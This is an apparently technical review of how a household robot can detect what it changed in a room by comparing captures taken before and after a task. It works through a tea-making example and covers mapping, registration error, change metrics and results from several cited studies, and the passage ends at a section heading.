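# Detecting what a robot changed by comparing a scene before and after its task

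## What a before-and-after comparison should deliver

Scene change detection means finding physical differences between two recordings of the same place from different times. *Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition* (Thorne, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earliest geometric methods compared laser surveys from aircraft to find new or demolished buildings. Research on robots extended the task to indoor scenes, as in *ChangeSim* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of simulated warehouses for patrol robots that have to notice missing or unfamiliar objects.

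A household robot can apply the same method to its own work by recording the room before it starts a task and again when it has finished. Each recording, whether images, depth measurements or video, is called a capture. A change report lists the differences between the two captures and goes to a person or an automatic safety check. It is meant to highlight changes that nobody asked for, especially any residual hazard, which is a danger that remains in the room after the robot has stopped.

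Suppose a robot makes tea in a kitchen. The before and after captures together show 60 objects, including furniture and appliances, and seven of them differ. The mug has moved from the draining rack to the table, as the resident wanted. The kettle is now at the edge of the counter, and a towel that hung on the oven rail is on the hob. A drawer is ajar, the milk is out of the fridge, and a button battery that was in the drawer is on the floor. The resident also moved a chair while the robot was working.

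### Success checks and change reports

A success check determines whether the robot reached its goal. The tea is on the table, so this episode passes. *InSight* (2026), which describes a way for robots to acquire skills from their own trials, uses the same input as a change report, one image from before the action and one from after. But the only question in its prompt is whether the robot completed the task, so the answer would be yes even if the towel were in plain view in the second image.

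Even the narrow question of whether an attempt succeeded is hard to answer from a recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen judges based on vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and answer in text) on 2,197 manipulation attempts. The best judge had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success.

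Even a perfect check of task success would leave most of the scene unexamined. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on the simulated household chores of the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. The benchmark's score depends only on the final state of the target objects, so a robot that drops the knife on the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points.

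Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measured how much success rates fall under a stricter count. They accepted a simulated run only if the robot moved no bystander object by more than 1 cm, turned none by more than 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), and did not press on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. In cluttered scenes, the best of three models succeeded in 61% of runs by the ordinary count and 48% by the strict one. Comparing captures from before and after the task would miss some of these faults, since an arm may press on a cupboard without moving anything. But disturbed objects were more common, occurring in 27% of runs, compared with 8% for excessive force on furniture.

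*RoboPRO* covers everything that happens during a run, but the end state matters most for a change report. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists as a separate risk the case where the robot meets its goal but a person, an appliance or an object remains in a dangerous state. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks and found that about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. The share was about 84% in the 30 tasks where the danger lay in the final state, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. These are not base rates for a home robot, because every task contained a hazard and an easy unsafe route to the goal, but they show that passing a success check is weak evidence that the room is safe.

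All these safety scores come from simulators, which track the exact position of every object. Those positions aren't available in a real kitchen, so the robot has to work out what moved by comparing its captures from before and after the task.

### Five kinds of change

*SceneDiff* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 350 pairs of real videos, defines three kinds of change. An object is *added* if it is present only in the later capture, *removed* if it is present only in the earlier one, and *moved* if it is in both at different positions. *FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a fourth kind, in which an object is *replaced* by another of similar shape that fills the same space. The fifth is a *change of state*, in which an object stays in the same place but its condition changes. Examples in *Textual Scene Mapper* (2026) include a refrigerator door that goes from closed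 to open and a lamp that goes from off to on.

The first three definitions concern what the captures show, which is not always what happened. The milk and battery count as added because they were behind closed fronts during the first capture, even though nobody brought them into the kitchen. The mug, kettle, towel and chair moved, and the drawer changed state. Nothing in this kitchen was removed or replaced. If the robot had thrown the towel away, that would count as a removal, and if the resident had swapped one mug for a nearly identical one in the same spot, that would count as a replacement.

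Studies draw the borders between kinds of change differently. "Moved" needs a minimum distance. Suppose the robot pushed the kettle 4 cm, leaving it precariously at the counter edge. That would count as a disturbance under the 1 cm limit of Li and colleagues, but not under the 10 cm limit that Rasouli and colleagues apply to supporting objects such as chopping boards. Xu and colleagues do not model movement, and record a displaced object as one disappearance and one new arrival. The towel's move from rail to hob would therefore produce two entries where a reader wants one.

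Replacements range from easy to very hard to detect. *Argos* (2026) gives the example of a bowl replacing a cup, which can be detected from shape alone. When one box replaces another of the same size, the geometry barely changes, and only a label or a bit of wrapping tells them apart. Some replacements can't be identified from the captures at all. Wu and colleagues point out that if one of several identical cans leaves the table and another takes its place, the captures look exactly as they would if only the second can had moved.

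Evidence is thinnest for state changes. *OASIS-Map* (2026) excludes them from its evaluation, giving a door opening as an example, and Wu and colleagues leave them to future work. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) does provide a way to record them, treating "open" or "closed" as an attribute of an object in the map that can vary over time. But a good detection score on most current benchmarks doesn't show whether a system would notice that a drawer had been opened or closed.

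### From two captures to a report

The robot records the room before and after the task. Software aligns both captures in one coordinate frame, a step called registration, so that each spot in the room has the same coordinates in both. It then compares the captures object by object, decides which individual objects appear in both, and lists the differences. A further check, often by a VLM, reviews each entry, and a threshold removes those with too little evidence. For the remaining entries, the system works out whether the robot caused the change and ranks the changes by the danger they leave. Errors in early steps can carry through to the last. If registration is off by 5 cm, a towel that never left its rail can still be reported at the end as a phantom change, meaning one that did not happen.

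Existing technology provides much of the groundwork. A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, so a towel on a hob shows up as a surface slightly higher than the hob was. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates where the camera was at each moment while it builds a map of the room. Park and colleagues used those positions to match each new frame with the earlier frame taken from the nearest viewpoint. This pairing was the bottleneck for the change detectors they tested, and dust and poor light made it worse.

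Vision models pretrained on large image collections can outline objects, describe their appearance in a way that stays consistent across viewpoints, and recover a room's 3D layout from ordinary video. Wu and colleagues built their own detector, also called SceneDiff, by combining one model for each of these jobs (SAM, DINOv3 and π³), without further training.

For the tea kitchen, the ideal report would have seven entries, the dangerous ones first.

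| Object | Kind of change | Before | After | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button battery | Added | Not visible | Floor, below the drawer | Left by the robot |
| Towel | Moved | Oven rail | Hob | Left by the robot |
| Kettle | Moved | Back of the counter | Counter edge | Left by the robot |
| Drawer | State | Closed | Ajar | Left by the robot |
| Milk | Added | Not visible | Counter | Left by the robot |
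| Chair | Moved | At the table | By the door | Moved by the resident |
| Mug | Moved | Draining rack | Table | Requested |

Each entry would include a picture from each capture and a confidence level. The report would also list the places that only one capture shows, because they can't be compared and shouldn't be counted as unchanged. It would leave out the other 53 objects.

The usual ways of shortening a list of changes suit other purposes. *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tracks changes only in objects relevant to the robot's tasks, such as the tools in a workshop but not the papers on the bench. A battery has nothing to do with tea, so that filter would drop the worst item in the room. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) counts unintended changes in generated images by discarding every object that the instruction names, since those are supposed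 to move. If the instruction mentioned the kettle, this method would leave its position at the counter edge off the list. *StateScribe* (2026) caps its output at three changes, gives extra attention to furniture and omits slight movements, which would favor reporting the chair.

### Counting hits and false alarms

If 7 of the 60 objects in a kitchen have changed, a detector that reports nothing is still right about the other 53, an accuracy of 88%. Researchers therefore use measures that give no credit for leaving unchanged objects out of the report. Suppose a report has ten entries, of which five are real changes and five are shadows or reflections. *Precision* is the share of entries that are real, 5 out of 10, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of real changes that the report includes, 5 out of 7, or 0.71. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.71 / (0.50 + 0.71), or 0.59. F1 is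 convenient for ranking methods, but it gives a missed battery and a reported shadow the same weight, and in a kitchen those errors don't matter equally.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures whether the detector marked the right spot. It is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the towel fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 4 pixels to one side, the squares share 9,600 of the 10,400 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.92. With the same shift, a battery of 10 by 10 pixels shares only 60 of 140 pixels with its prediction, for an IoU of 0.43. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for a match at 0.5, so the towel counts as found, while the battery counts as a miss and its predicted outline as a false alarm.

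*Average precision* (AP) also rewards a detector for ranking real changes above false ones. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precisions at each real change in the list, ordered by confidence, divided by the total number of real changes in the scene. If only the towel and the battery had changed, and the detector listed towel, shadow, battery, the precisions would be 1/1 and 2/3 and the AP 0.83. If the shadow came first, the precisions would be 1/2 and 2/3 and the AP 0.58.

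Papers often multiply AP by 100. The version of AP that best fits a change report scores each changed object once per scene, over all frames of both videos. Wu and colleagues' detector scored 22.8 by that measure on everyday scenes and 10.6 on first-person kitchen videos. Xie, Li and Meng (2026) reached 37.8 and 20.6 in *Is It Still There?*. These scores show that cluttered kitchens are hard, but 20.6 does not mean that the method finds only a fifth of the changes, because outlines and ranking also affect the score.

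### The battery and the shadows

The method of Thorne and colleagues marks a point in one map as a candidate change if its average distance to the nearest points in the other map exceeds a threshold, which sets the smallest change the method can detect. A button battery is a few millimetres thick, so a 1 cm threshold would miss one lying flat on the floor. A 2 mm threshold might detect it, but would also flag every surface on which the two maps disagree by more than 2 mm. Recent laser mapping is accurate to about a centimetre, so that could be most of the room. The method also excludes the ground before comparing the maps. This is sensible for detecting fallen trees and car doors, but a thin battery would probably be excluded with the floor.

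Colour images show the battery more plainly, but also shadows, reflections and clutter. Xie and colleagues measured the resulting false alarms with no-change controls, which are pairs of captures made by splitting a single video in two. Three recent VLMs reported changes in 83% to 93% of the pairs. Training one of them on 40 annotated video pairs cut its false alarms to 9% of the pairs whose two parts had similar viewpoints. It still reported changes in 70% of the pairs whose parts faced different areas of the scene, mostly objects visible in only one part.

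The trained model also missed many changes, finding only 57% of added objects, 36% of removed ones and 34% of moved ones. An added object is visible in the later capture, but a removed object leaves only an empty place, and detecting a move requires finding both the empty place and the new one. Judging only by the kind of change, the model is more likely to detect the milk than the towel on the hob.

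A stricter threshold would have prevented some of those false alarms but caused even more misses. Xie and colleagues got better results by using 3D geometry to locate where each object had been, then asking an untrained VLM whether the object was still there. On the controls with differing views, the VLM's false alarms fell from 93% to 12%. At the same precision as the SceneDiff detector, their method found 62% of removed objects and 65% of moved ones, while the detector found 52% and 59%.

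## Recording the room and keeping an object-level memory

To check whether an object is still in its place, the robot needs a record of that place from before the task. It can't collect missing details afterward if, for example, a towel is no longer on its rail. The record therefore has to include the shape of the room's surfaces, the individual objects with their positions and appearance, and which parts of the room the camera saw to be empty.

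A record of the room can easily omit empty space. When the robot finds a battery on the floor, it can count the battery as newly arrived only if it looked at that patch of floor earlier and found nothing. A list of objects doesn't show this, because it has no entry for either bare floor or floor the camera never covered.

Xu and colleagues store geometry, object identity and appearance in their reference map. For appearance, they add a Gaussian splatting model, a set of small coloured 3D blobs from which software can render new views. They assume a semi-static scene, in which objects stay still during each visit but may move between visits. If each of the two captures counts as a visit, the tea task fits this assumption unless the resident moves a chair during a capture.

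### Fusing depth images into a surface

A single depth image is noisy and shows only the near side of things, so mapping systems merge many of them, often in a truncated signed distance field (TSDF). The software divides the room into small cubes, called voxels, and stores in each an estimate of its distance to the nearest surface, positive in front of the surface and negative behind it. It cuts off distances beyond a few centimetres, hence "truncated". Each new depth image gives a new distance d for the voxels in view, and the stored distance D becomes a weighted average:

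D_new = (W × D + w × d) / (W + w)

W is the accumulated weight of the earlier images and w is the weight of the new one. The surface lies where D passes through zero. If a voxel has no weight, the camera never observed it. If the software also updates voxels well in front of surfaces, a voxel with some weight and the largest positive distance was seen to be empty.

The averaging that removes noise also makes the map slower to show changes. Suppose 20 images place a voxel 1 cm inside the kettle, so D is −1 cm. The robot then moves the kettle, and each new image gives the voxel a distance of +4 cm, the cut-off. After four such images the average is (20 × −1 + 4 × 4) / 24, or −0.17 cm, and the map still shows a kettle in the old spot. In *POCD*, Qian, Chatrath and colleagues (2022) found leftovers of this kind in a warehouse, where a plain TSDF map had double walls after stacks of boxes moved.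 Keeping two separate maps is safer for a change report than merging the second capture into the first.

Voxel size limits the detail a grid can record. A kitchen of 4 by 3 by 2.5 m holds 240,000 voxels at 5 cm, the size at which Qian and colleagues timed their system, or 240 million at 5 mm. Even the finer grid would barely capture the battery, so the record must also include the colour images. Two minutes of colour and depth at one frame per second and 640 by 360 pixels take about 140 MB uncompressed, which is small enough to keep every frame, along with the camera's position, in case a later step needs them.

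### Cutting out the objects

A TSDF doesn't separate the kettle from the counter it stands on. Qian and colleagues first run a neural network that assigns each pixel one of 16 classes, then use the depth measurements to place the labelled pixels in 3D. They remove the ground and cluster the remaining points that are close together and share a class, so two mugs that touch would probably become one object. Each cluster becomes an entry in an object-level map, with a position, a bounding box, a class and a small TSDF of its own.

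*Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed list of classes. It outlines objects with SAM, as Wu and colleagues do, and uses a second pretrained model, CLIP, to describe each outlined region's appearance as a list of numbers. This also produces spurious objects that appear only briefly. *Khronos* (Schmid, Abate and colleagues, 2024) discards any object with fewer than 15 observations, which removes many such spurious objects but could also remove a real object that the camera passed quickly.

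### How long an old entry stays credible

A household robot will usually have a map from earlier days, and reusing it saves time. But some entries will be out of date because objects have moved while the robot wasn't watching. Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* that only the result of the motion is observable in a semi-static scene.

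Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, approach this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the waiting time until some event. Their persistence filter keeps a probability p that an object is still in its place. It needs the rate λ at which such objects leave (so 1/λ is the expected stay), the chance M that the detector misses an object that is there, and the chance F that it reports one that is gone. While nobody looks, the probability decays. After a time t it is

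q = p × e^(−λt)

If the detector then finds the object, the new probability is

p_new = (1 − M) × q / [(1 − M) × q + F × (1 − q)]

If the detector checks the place and finds nothing, it is

p_new = M × q / [M × q + (1 − F) × (1 − q)]

If the place is out of view, only the decay applies. This two-step version follows *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) and gives the same result as the original filter when λ is constant.

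Canh and colleagues list chairs among the objects that stay in place for 5 to 14 days, so this example assumes an expected stay of 10 days for a kitchen chair (λ = 0.1 per day). It also assumes that both error rates are 0.1. The robot records the chair on Monday, which makes p = 1, and checks the place three more times.

| Observation | Before looking (q) | Result | After looking (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
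| Tuesday | 0.90 | Found | 0.99 |
| Wednesday | 0.89 | Not found | 0.48 |
| Wednesday, a minute later | 0.48 | Not found | 0.09 |

On Tuesday, for example, the updated probability is 0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.095), or 0.99. After one failed look on Wednesday, it is unclear whether the object is still there, and after a second, it is very likely gone. For a mug with an expected stay of two days, the first miss alone would have lowered the probability to 0.13.

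The formula treats the two misses as independent. If the same glare hides the chair both times, the second look adds no information, but the formula still lowers the probability. The value of p is also ambiguous. If the robot had not looked at the chair for a week after Tuesday, p would have dropped to 0.49, about the same as after the single miss. A change report needs to distinguish a chair the robot hasn't checked recently from one it looked for and didn't find, so the map should store when the robot last checked each place and what it found.

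The expected stays describe what people do over days, so they are a poor guide to a robot's ten-minute task. Suppose the robot records the chair, works for ten minutes and then can't find it. With the same settings, the filter still gives a probability of 0.99 that the chair is in place, and 0.66 after three failed looks, because chairs rarely move in any ten-minute period. Rosen and colleagues allow λ to vary over time, so a designer could raise it sharply for objects near the robot while it works.

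In simulations with a single object, Rosen and colleagues found that their filter made better decisions about what to delete than a rule that relies on the latest detection. The filter's weak point is the choice of λ, because a constant rate can't reflect that a mug may sit untouched for months. Canh and colleagues first estimate an object's rate from the histories of objects with similar looks and size, then adjust it as evidence comes in. Their predictions beat those of a fixed-rate persistence filter on 116 of 120 simulated sequences. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) adds recurring patterns so that a map can also predict where an object will be next.

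### Measuring how well an object still fits

The persistence filter takes only "found" or "not found" as input. POCD also measures how much the new depth data differ from the object's stored shape. It builds one TSDF from the object's stored points and another from the new points, both from the current camera position, and averages the absolute difference over the voxels they share. If the object has not moved, the result is close to zero.

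Each object has a stationarity score, the estimated probability that it is still where the map has it. The score is α / (α + β), where α counts observations that fit the stored object and β counts those that don't. For each new observation, Qian and colleagues compare two explanations. If the object stayed, the measured change should fall on a bell curve around the current estimate of the change, which starts at zero. If it moved, any change up to a set maximum is equally likely. The better the first explanation fits, the more of the observation goes to α. The object's class also adds to one of the counts, α for a shelf and β for something mobile.

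If we ignore its class, an object with α = 8 and β = 2 has a score of 0.80. One clear mismatch lowers the score to 8/11, or 0.73, and seven in a row bring it below 0.5, which takes less than two seconds at the system's average speed of 4.6 frames per second. But consecutive frames often share the same error. In one warehouse run, inaccurate recorded camera positions lowered the score of a wall of boxes, and the score recovered only after more observations.

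On a warehouse route where boxes had moved, 80% of the space that POCD's map marked as occupied was actually occupied, compared with 61% for a plain TSDF map and 77% for the best alternative. These figures measure how accurate the final map was in 20 cm voxels, not how many changes the system detected. POCD also assumes that objects are rigid and slide or turn on the floor, so it isn't suited to objects like towels. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), for example, still uses its object model.

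### Evidence that a place is empty

POCD lowers an object's score when enough of the object should be inside the camera's field of view but no detection matches it. That test alone can't distinguish a missing kettle from one hidden behind a cereal box. Khronos handles this case by storing the ray from the camera to each point it maps on walls, floors and other background surfaces. The space along the ray must have been empty at the time, or the camera would not have seen the background.

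To check whether the kettle is still in its old spot, Khronos takes points on the kettle's stored surface and looks up later rays that pass through them. If a ray continued to a wall well behind the point, the point was empty. If it ended close to the point, the kettle may still be there, and if it ended well in front, something blocked the view. Khronos marks the kettle as absent if at least 60% of the rays within a five-second window show empty space.

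"Close" means within 30 cm in the published settings. This suits chairs and recycling bins, but it would miss many changes in a kitchen. If someone takes a towel off the hob, the rays end on the hob about a centimetre behind where the towel was, and Khronos still counts the towel as present. It would also miss the removal of a kettle that stood 10 cm from the wall, if the camera faces the wall. A much smaller tolerance would help only if the depth data and the alignment of the captures were good enough to support it.

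In a small real-world test, 87% of the changes Khronos reported were real, and it found 67% of the changes that had occurred. In a simulated apartment with more clutter, its precision was 31% and its recall 69%, even with perfect camera positions and object labels. With estimated camera positions, precision fell to 21% and recall to 63%. These simulated scores are averages over the whole run and include changes the robot had not yet been able to see, so the recall of the finished map may be higher. On the same simulated scenes, Bogenberger and colleagues got better results by comparing appearance as well as shape. They point out that objects such as a vase are too small to detect reliably from geometry alone.

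### Revisiting what is probably out of date

Bogenberger and colleagues use POCD's score to decide where the robot should look. While an object is out of view, its score decays, faster for a chair than for a coffee table, because a language model has labelled chairs as things that people move. The decay stops at the threshold for removal, so an object isn't removed from the map just because the robot has been elsewhere. The robot favours places with objects whose scores are around 0.4, since a higher score suggests that little has changed and a very low one is little help in deciding where to search.

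The researchers moved, added and removed objects in a single office and in a pair of offices joined by a hallway. They then compared this strategy with patrolling a 2 m grid and with visiting random destinations. The robot had five minutes in the single office and ten in the pair. A moved object counted as one removal and one addition.

| Route | Additions found, one office | Removals found, one office | Additions found, two offices | Removals found, two offices |
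|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely outdated places | 91% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Patrol | 91% | 82% | 25% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 91% | 38% | 40% |

In the larger space, the targeted route did far better because the robot passed quickly through the hallway to rooms where more had changed. The percentages there are consistent with only about eight additions and five removals in total, so a single object shifts them a lot. In a single room, all three routes did well. Thorough coverage therefore matters more than a targeted route in a kitchen, though targeting could help a robot that looks after a whole flat.

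Updating the map also made its contents more reliable. In the single office, precision, the share of mapped objects that were actually present, was 90% with updating and 39% when the system could not delete anything. Recall was lower with updating, at 72% compared with 84%. In the two offices, precision was 82% with updating and 36% without, and recall was 68% either way. The updated maps therefore lacked more than a quarter of the objects. If such a map is the record of the scene before the task, the system can wrongly report a missing object as added when the robot first notices it afterward.

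### Choosing the before capture

A fresh capture narrows down when a change happened, though an old map may cover more of the room. Schmid and colleagues place an object's disappearance between the last time it was visible and the first time its place was seen empty, and take the midpoint as the best estimate. If the robot last saw the kettle in its old spot at 8:00 and finds it elsewhere at 16:00, the best estimate is noon, which could be hours before the robot was asked to make tea. If a capture at 15:50 shows the kettle still in its old spot, the window shrinks to ten minutes.

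However, a complete fresh capture of the single office can take up to five minutes, about as long as making tea. One compromise is to keep the old map as an inventory and, just before the task, record again everything the robot might touch or bump into. For tea, that means the draining rack, the counter, the hob and oven rail, the table, the fronts of the fridge and drawers, and the floor along the way. The robot doesn't have to repeat its exact path when it records the room after the task. *OASIS-Map*, for instance, can handle different routes and partial views by matching small image patches.

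Coverage also depends on distance. At 2 m, an image 640 pixels wide from a camera with a 70-degree view spans about 2.8 m, so a 20 mm battery is less than five pixels wide. At 50 cm, the battery is about 18 pixels wide. A distant view of the floor can therefore show that no chair was there, but it is weak evidence that no battery was there. The record should note whether the robot looked at each area and from what distance.

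Later analysis cannot fill a gap in the before record. If the robot never looked under the table, a battery found there may have fallen during the task or been there for a month. If it recorded the floor but not the inside of the drawer, it can tell that the battery is new on the floor, but not whether it came from the drawer or whether a second one is missing. The robot could close much of this gap by recording the inside of the drawer and the fridge when it first opens them, before it reaches in. The before record for each place would then be completed at a different time, and the change report could list the milk and the battery as moved objects instead of new ones.

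## Aligning the two captures

The second capture of the kitchen has its own coordinate system, so the same corner of the table has different positions in the two captures. Registration must find the rotation and shift that align them.

### From a rough position to a close fit

The first step is relocalisation, working out where the camera is in the earlier map. The mapping system in *Argos* summarises each image as a list of numbers and looks for earlier images with similar lists. A verified match locates the new map within the old one. The system then favours pairs of images that share at least half of their view and have depths that agree to within 15%.

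A match between images gives only a rough position. The iterative closest point method (ICP) refines it. ICP pairs each new 3D point p with the nearest old point q, then finds the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ |R p + t − q|²

It moves the new points accordingly, pairs them again, and repeats the cycle until the fit stops improving.

Objects that moved between the captures distort the alignment. If 5% of the pairs are 20 cm apart in the same direction and the rest fit exactly, the best shift is 5% of 20 cm, which puts the whole kitchen 1 cm out of place. Most systems therefore ignore pairs that are too far apart. ICP also needs corners and appliances in view, because a bare worktop fixes the new capture's height and tilt but lets it slide sideways without making the fit worse.

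A single rotation and shift can't correct distortion within a capture. Small tracking errors add up as the camera moves, so a map may be accurate near the start of the route but off by several centimetres at the end. When the robot returns to a place it has already recorded, the software can measure this drift and spread the correction along the route, which is called loop closure.

Langer, Patten and Vincze, in *Where Does It Belong?* (2022), also use the robot's own record of its motion, called odometry. Their camera tracking failed on bare surfaces, in badly exposed images and around symmetrical shapes. Before processing each frame, they replace the tracked camera pose E (its position and orientation) with a mixture of E and the pose P from odometry:

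E′ = λP + (1 − λ)E

The weight λ grows with the square of the disagreement and reaches 1 at 20 cm or 0.2 radian. If the orientations agree and the positions differ by 5 cm, λ is 0.06 and the tracking dominates. If the positions differ by 15 cm instead, λ is 0.56. The method works only if the odometry is reliable, as it was on the robot used.

### Reconstructing both captures together

A newer approach gives the images from both captures to one neural network, which estimates every camera's pose and the distance to the surface at every pixel. The network is called "feed-forward" because it does this in a single pass. Walls, cupboards and other things that stayed in place allow it to align the two captures. Wu and colleagues use one such network, π³, and found its camera poses much more accurate than those from COLMAP, a widely used program that matches distinctive points across images.

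VGGT, an earlier network of this kind, expresses the whole scene relative to one reference image, and a poor choice of reference can spoil the reconstruction. *π³* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the reference. Its network describes each surface relative to the camera that captured it and learns from the relative poses of all pairs of cameras, so the order of the images makes no difference.

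The choice of network strongly affects change detection. When Wu and colleagues replaced π³ with VGGT and left the rest of their detector unchanged, its average precision per scene fell from 22.8 to 14.1 on everyday scenes. With FASt3R, which produces much noisier geometry, it fell to 0.4.

π³ recovers the shape of a room but not its absolute size, so a robot needs a depth camera or a known distance to convert the result to centimetres. For a demonstration in which a robot tidied a table, Wu and colleagues aligned the network's output with a depth image.

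### The effect of half a degree

A rotation error displaces a surface by about the surface's distance from the camera times the error in radians. Half a degree is 0.0087 radian, so a surface 4 m away appears 3.5 cm from its true position, which is more than the width of a button battery (about 2 cm).

| Rotation error | Surface 1 m away | Surface 2 m away | Surface 4 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.2 cm | 0.3 cm | 0.7 cm |
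| 0.35° | 0.6 cm | 1.2 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 0.5° | 0.9 cm | 1.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 1° | 1.7 cm | 3.5 cm | 7.0 cm |

A rotation error of half a degree is realistic. On indoor videos from the ScanNet dataset, Wang and colleagues report a relative rotation error of 0.35 degrees for π³ and 0.38 for VGGT. The models' training data included ScanNet, so errors in an unfamiliar kitchen could be larger.

The direction of the alignment error determines what the false changes look like. If the tilt is wrong, the far end of the floor rises or sinks, and a comparison of heights flags a whole strip of it. If the error is sideways, a blank wall shifts along its own surface and still appears unchanged, but the edges of the kettle and fridge no longer line up, so the comparison marks thin outlines around them.

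Alignment error also limits how small a move the robot can reliably detect. If the error at an object is e, an object that never moved can appear to have moved by e, so the reporting threshold has to be at least e. An object that moved by a distance s can appear to have moved by as little as s − e. With the threshold at e, the apparent movement is sure to exceed it only if s is more than 2e. For an alignment error of half a degree, 2e is 7 cm at a distance of 4 m, so the robot could overlook a kettle pushed 4 cm to the edge of the counter. At 1 m, 2e is 1.7 cm, so the robot can detect the same push if the depth measurements are good enough.

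Moving closer doesn't make the battery's height much easier to detect. If the battery is 3 mm thick, e must be below 1.5 mm, which at 1 m requires a rotation error of less than 0.09 degrees. Colour images are also sensitive to misalignment. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a rotation error of half a degree shifts the centre by four pixels, almost the width of a battery 2 m away. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would then match most of the battery with the floor beside it.

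### Drift, viewpoint and light

False changes caused by drift tend to affect neighbouring objects in the same way. In *Object Change Detection for Autonomous Indoor Robots in Open-World Settings*, Langer (2023) found that 4.7% of the regions a real robot flagged as containing new objects were false detections, caused by localisation errors and noisy depth measurements. There were no false detections in simulation, where calibration was perfect. A detector tested only in simulation may therefore produce more false alarms in a real kitchen.

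A new viewpoint can cause false changes even when the alignment is perfect. Suppose a cereal box stands 1 m from the camera and 20 cm in front of a wall. If the camera moves 50 cm sideways, the edge of the box shifts by 50 × 20/100, or 10 cm, against the wall. This apparent shift between near and far objects is called parallax. A strip wide enough to hold a mug comes into view on one side of the box, and another disappears on the other side. A mug in the newly visible strip can look like an addition even if it was there before the task.

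Changes in lighting make objects look different even when they haven't moved. In one bedroom, a strong change in lighting led Wu and colleagues' detector to wrongly mark pillows and a quilt as changed. The lighting also made the alignment worse, which added to the false detections.

*Argos* measured the effect of lighting separately by editing the later images of real scenes. Extreme brightening reduced the overlap (IoU) between detected and true changes from 47.7% to 44.1%, because overexposure erases detail. Extreme darkening reduced it only to 47.0%. Each edit changed the whole image uniformly, so these results are weak evidence of how a moving shadow or a lamp switched on between captures would affect detection.

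### Objects out of view

An object out of view in the second capture may still be in place. *OASIS-Map* labels such an object "unknown" until the two visits share enough views to determine whether it is still there.

Treating unknown places as unchanged would hide real changes, although it would also reduce false alarms. In simulated homes, *Argos* counted any image that wasn't paired with one from the other visit as unchanged. The F1 score was 69% when at most 2% of the images were unpaired and 39% when at least 20% were. Part of the drop came from the scenes with many unpaired images also being harder. But every change in an unpaired image automatically counted as missed.

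### Comparing one surface at a time

Global differencing aligns the whole new map with the whole old one once, then compares them. If the map is distorted at one end of the room, everything there can look changed. Langer avoids this by aligning small parts of the room separately. A neural network labels surfaces such as tables, counters and the floor. The software finds the horizontal planes among these surfaces and treats each cluster of points above a plane as a possible new object.

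It then runs ICP twice. The first run fits the surface under the object to the nearest surface in the old map. The second lets the object slide and turn on that surface, to see whether it fits something that was there before. If less than 70% of the object overlaps with the old map, it counts as new.

In *PlaneSDF-based Change Detection for Long-term Dense Mapping*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2022) make a small map of whatever lies within 30 cm of each horizontal or vertical plane. The two captures must already be roughly aligned. The software pairs planes with similar positions and orientations, then corrects the remaining offset between each pair. A grid stores the height of objects above each plane, with 0 for bare surface and −1 for places the camera didn't see.

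The method flags a grid cell only if its height differs by more than 2 cm from all four nearest cells in the other capture, which allows for slight sideways errors. Comparing 3D shapes then removes some of the remaining false alarms.

Both studies used Langer's robot recordings of five rooms or parts of rooms. The table gives averages per room, with errors summed over all visits. Each room had about 52 new objects in total. F1 here is calculated over individual 3D points, not whole objects.

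| Method | F1 | Objects missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, OctoMap | 0.23 | 18.6 | 159.4 |
| Whole map, Meta-room | 0.21 | 18.2 | 215.4 |
| Around each object | 0.61 | 5.6 | 71.0 |
| Plane by plane | 0.76 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

Local comparison reduces false alarms, but part of the gain comes from ignoring small moves. Langer designed the method for tidying, where a slight shift in a lamp's position doesn't matter, and an object can move by up to about 20 cm and still count as unchanged. If a robot pushed a kettle 4 cm to the edge of the counter, ICP would slide the kettle's new shape back onto its old one, and the kettle would not be listed as changed. A change report could use the same two fits but record how far the second one moved the kettle.

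Fu and colleagues' 2 cm threshold is probably still too coarse for the towel and the battery. Their method also missed a baseball under a table because the height map did not record the ball's height correctly.

Langer and colleagues turned the recordings into ObChange, a dataset for sorting objects into static, moved, removed and new. Their system makes a separate, more detailed scan of each surface. Of the 961 objects across all pairs of visits, it detected 91.8% and categorised 64.2% correctly, with 141 false positives. The better of two comparison systems based on a standard object detector detected 75.8% and categorised 39.5% correctly, with 334 false positives.

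The surface-based system did less well on the kitchen counter, where it detected 83.3% of the objects and categorised only 40.8% correctly. It did not find the smallest object in the dataset, a marker pen, in any room.

### Recognising a failed alignment

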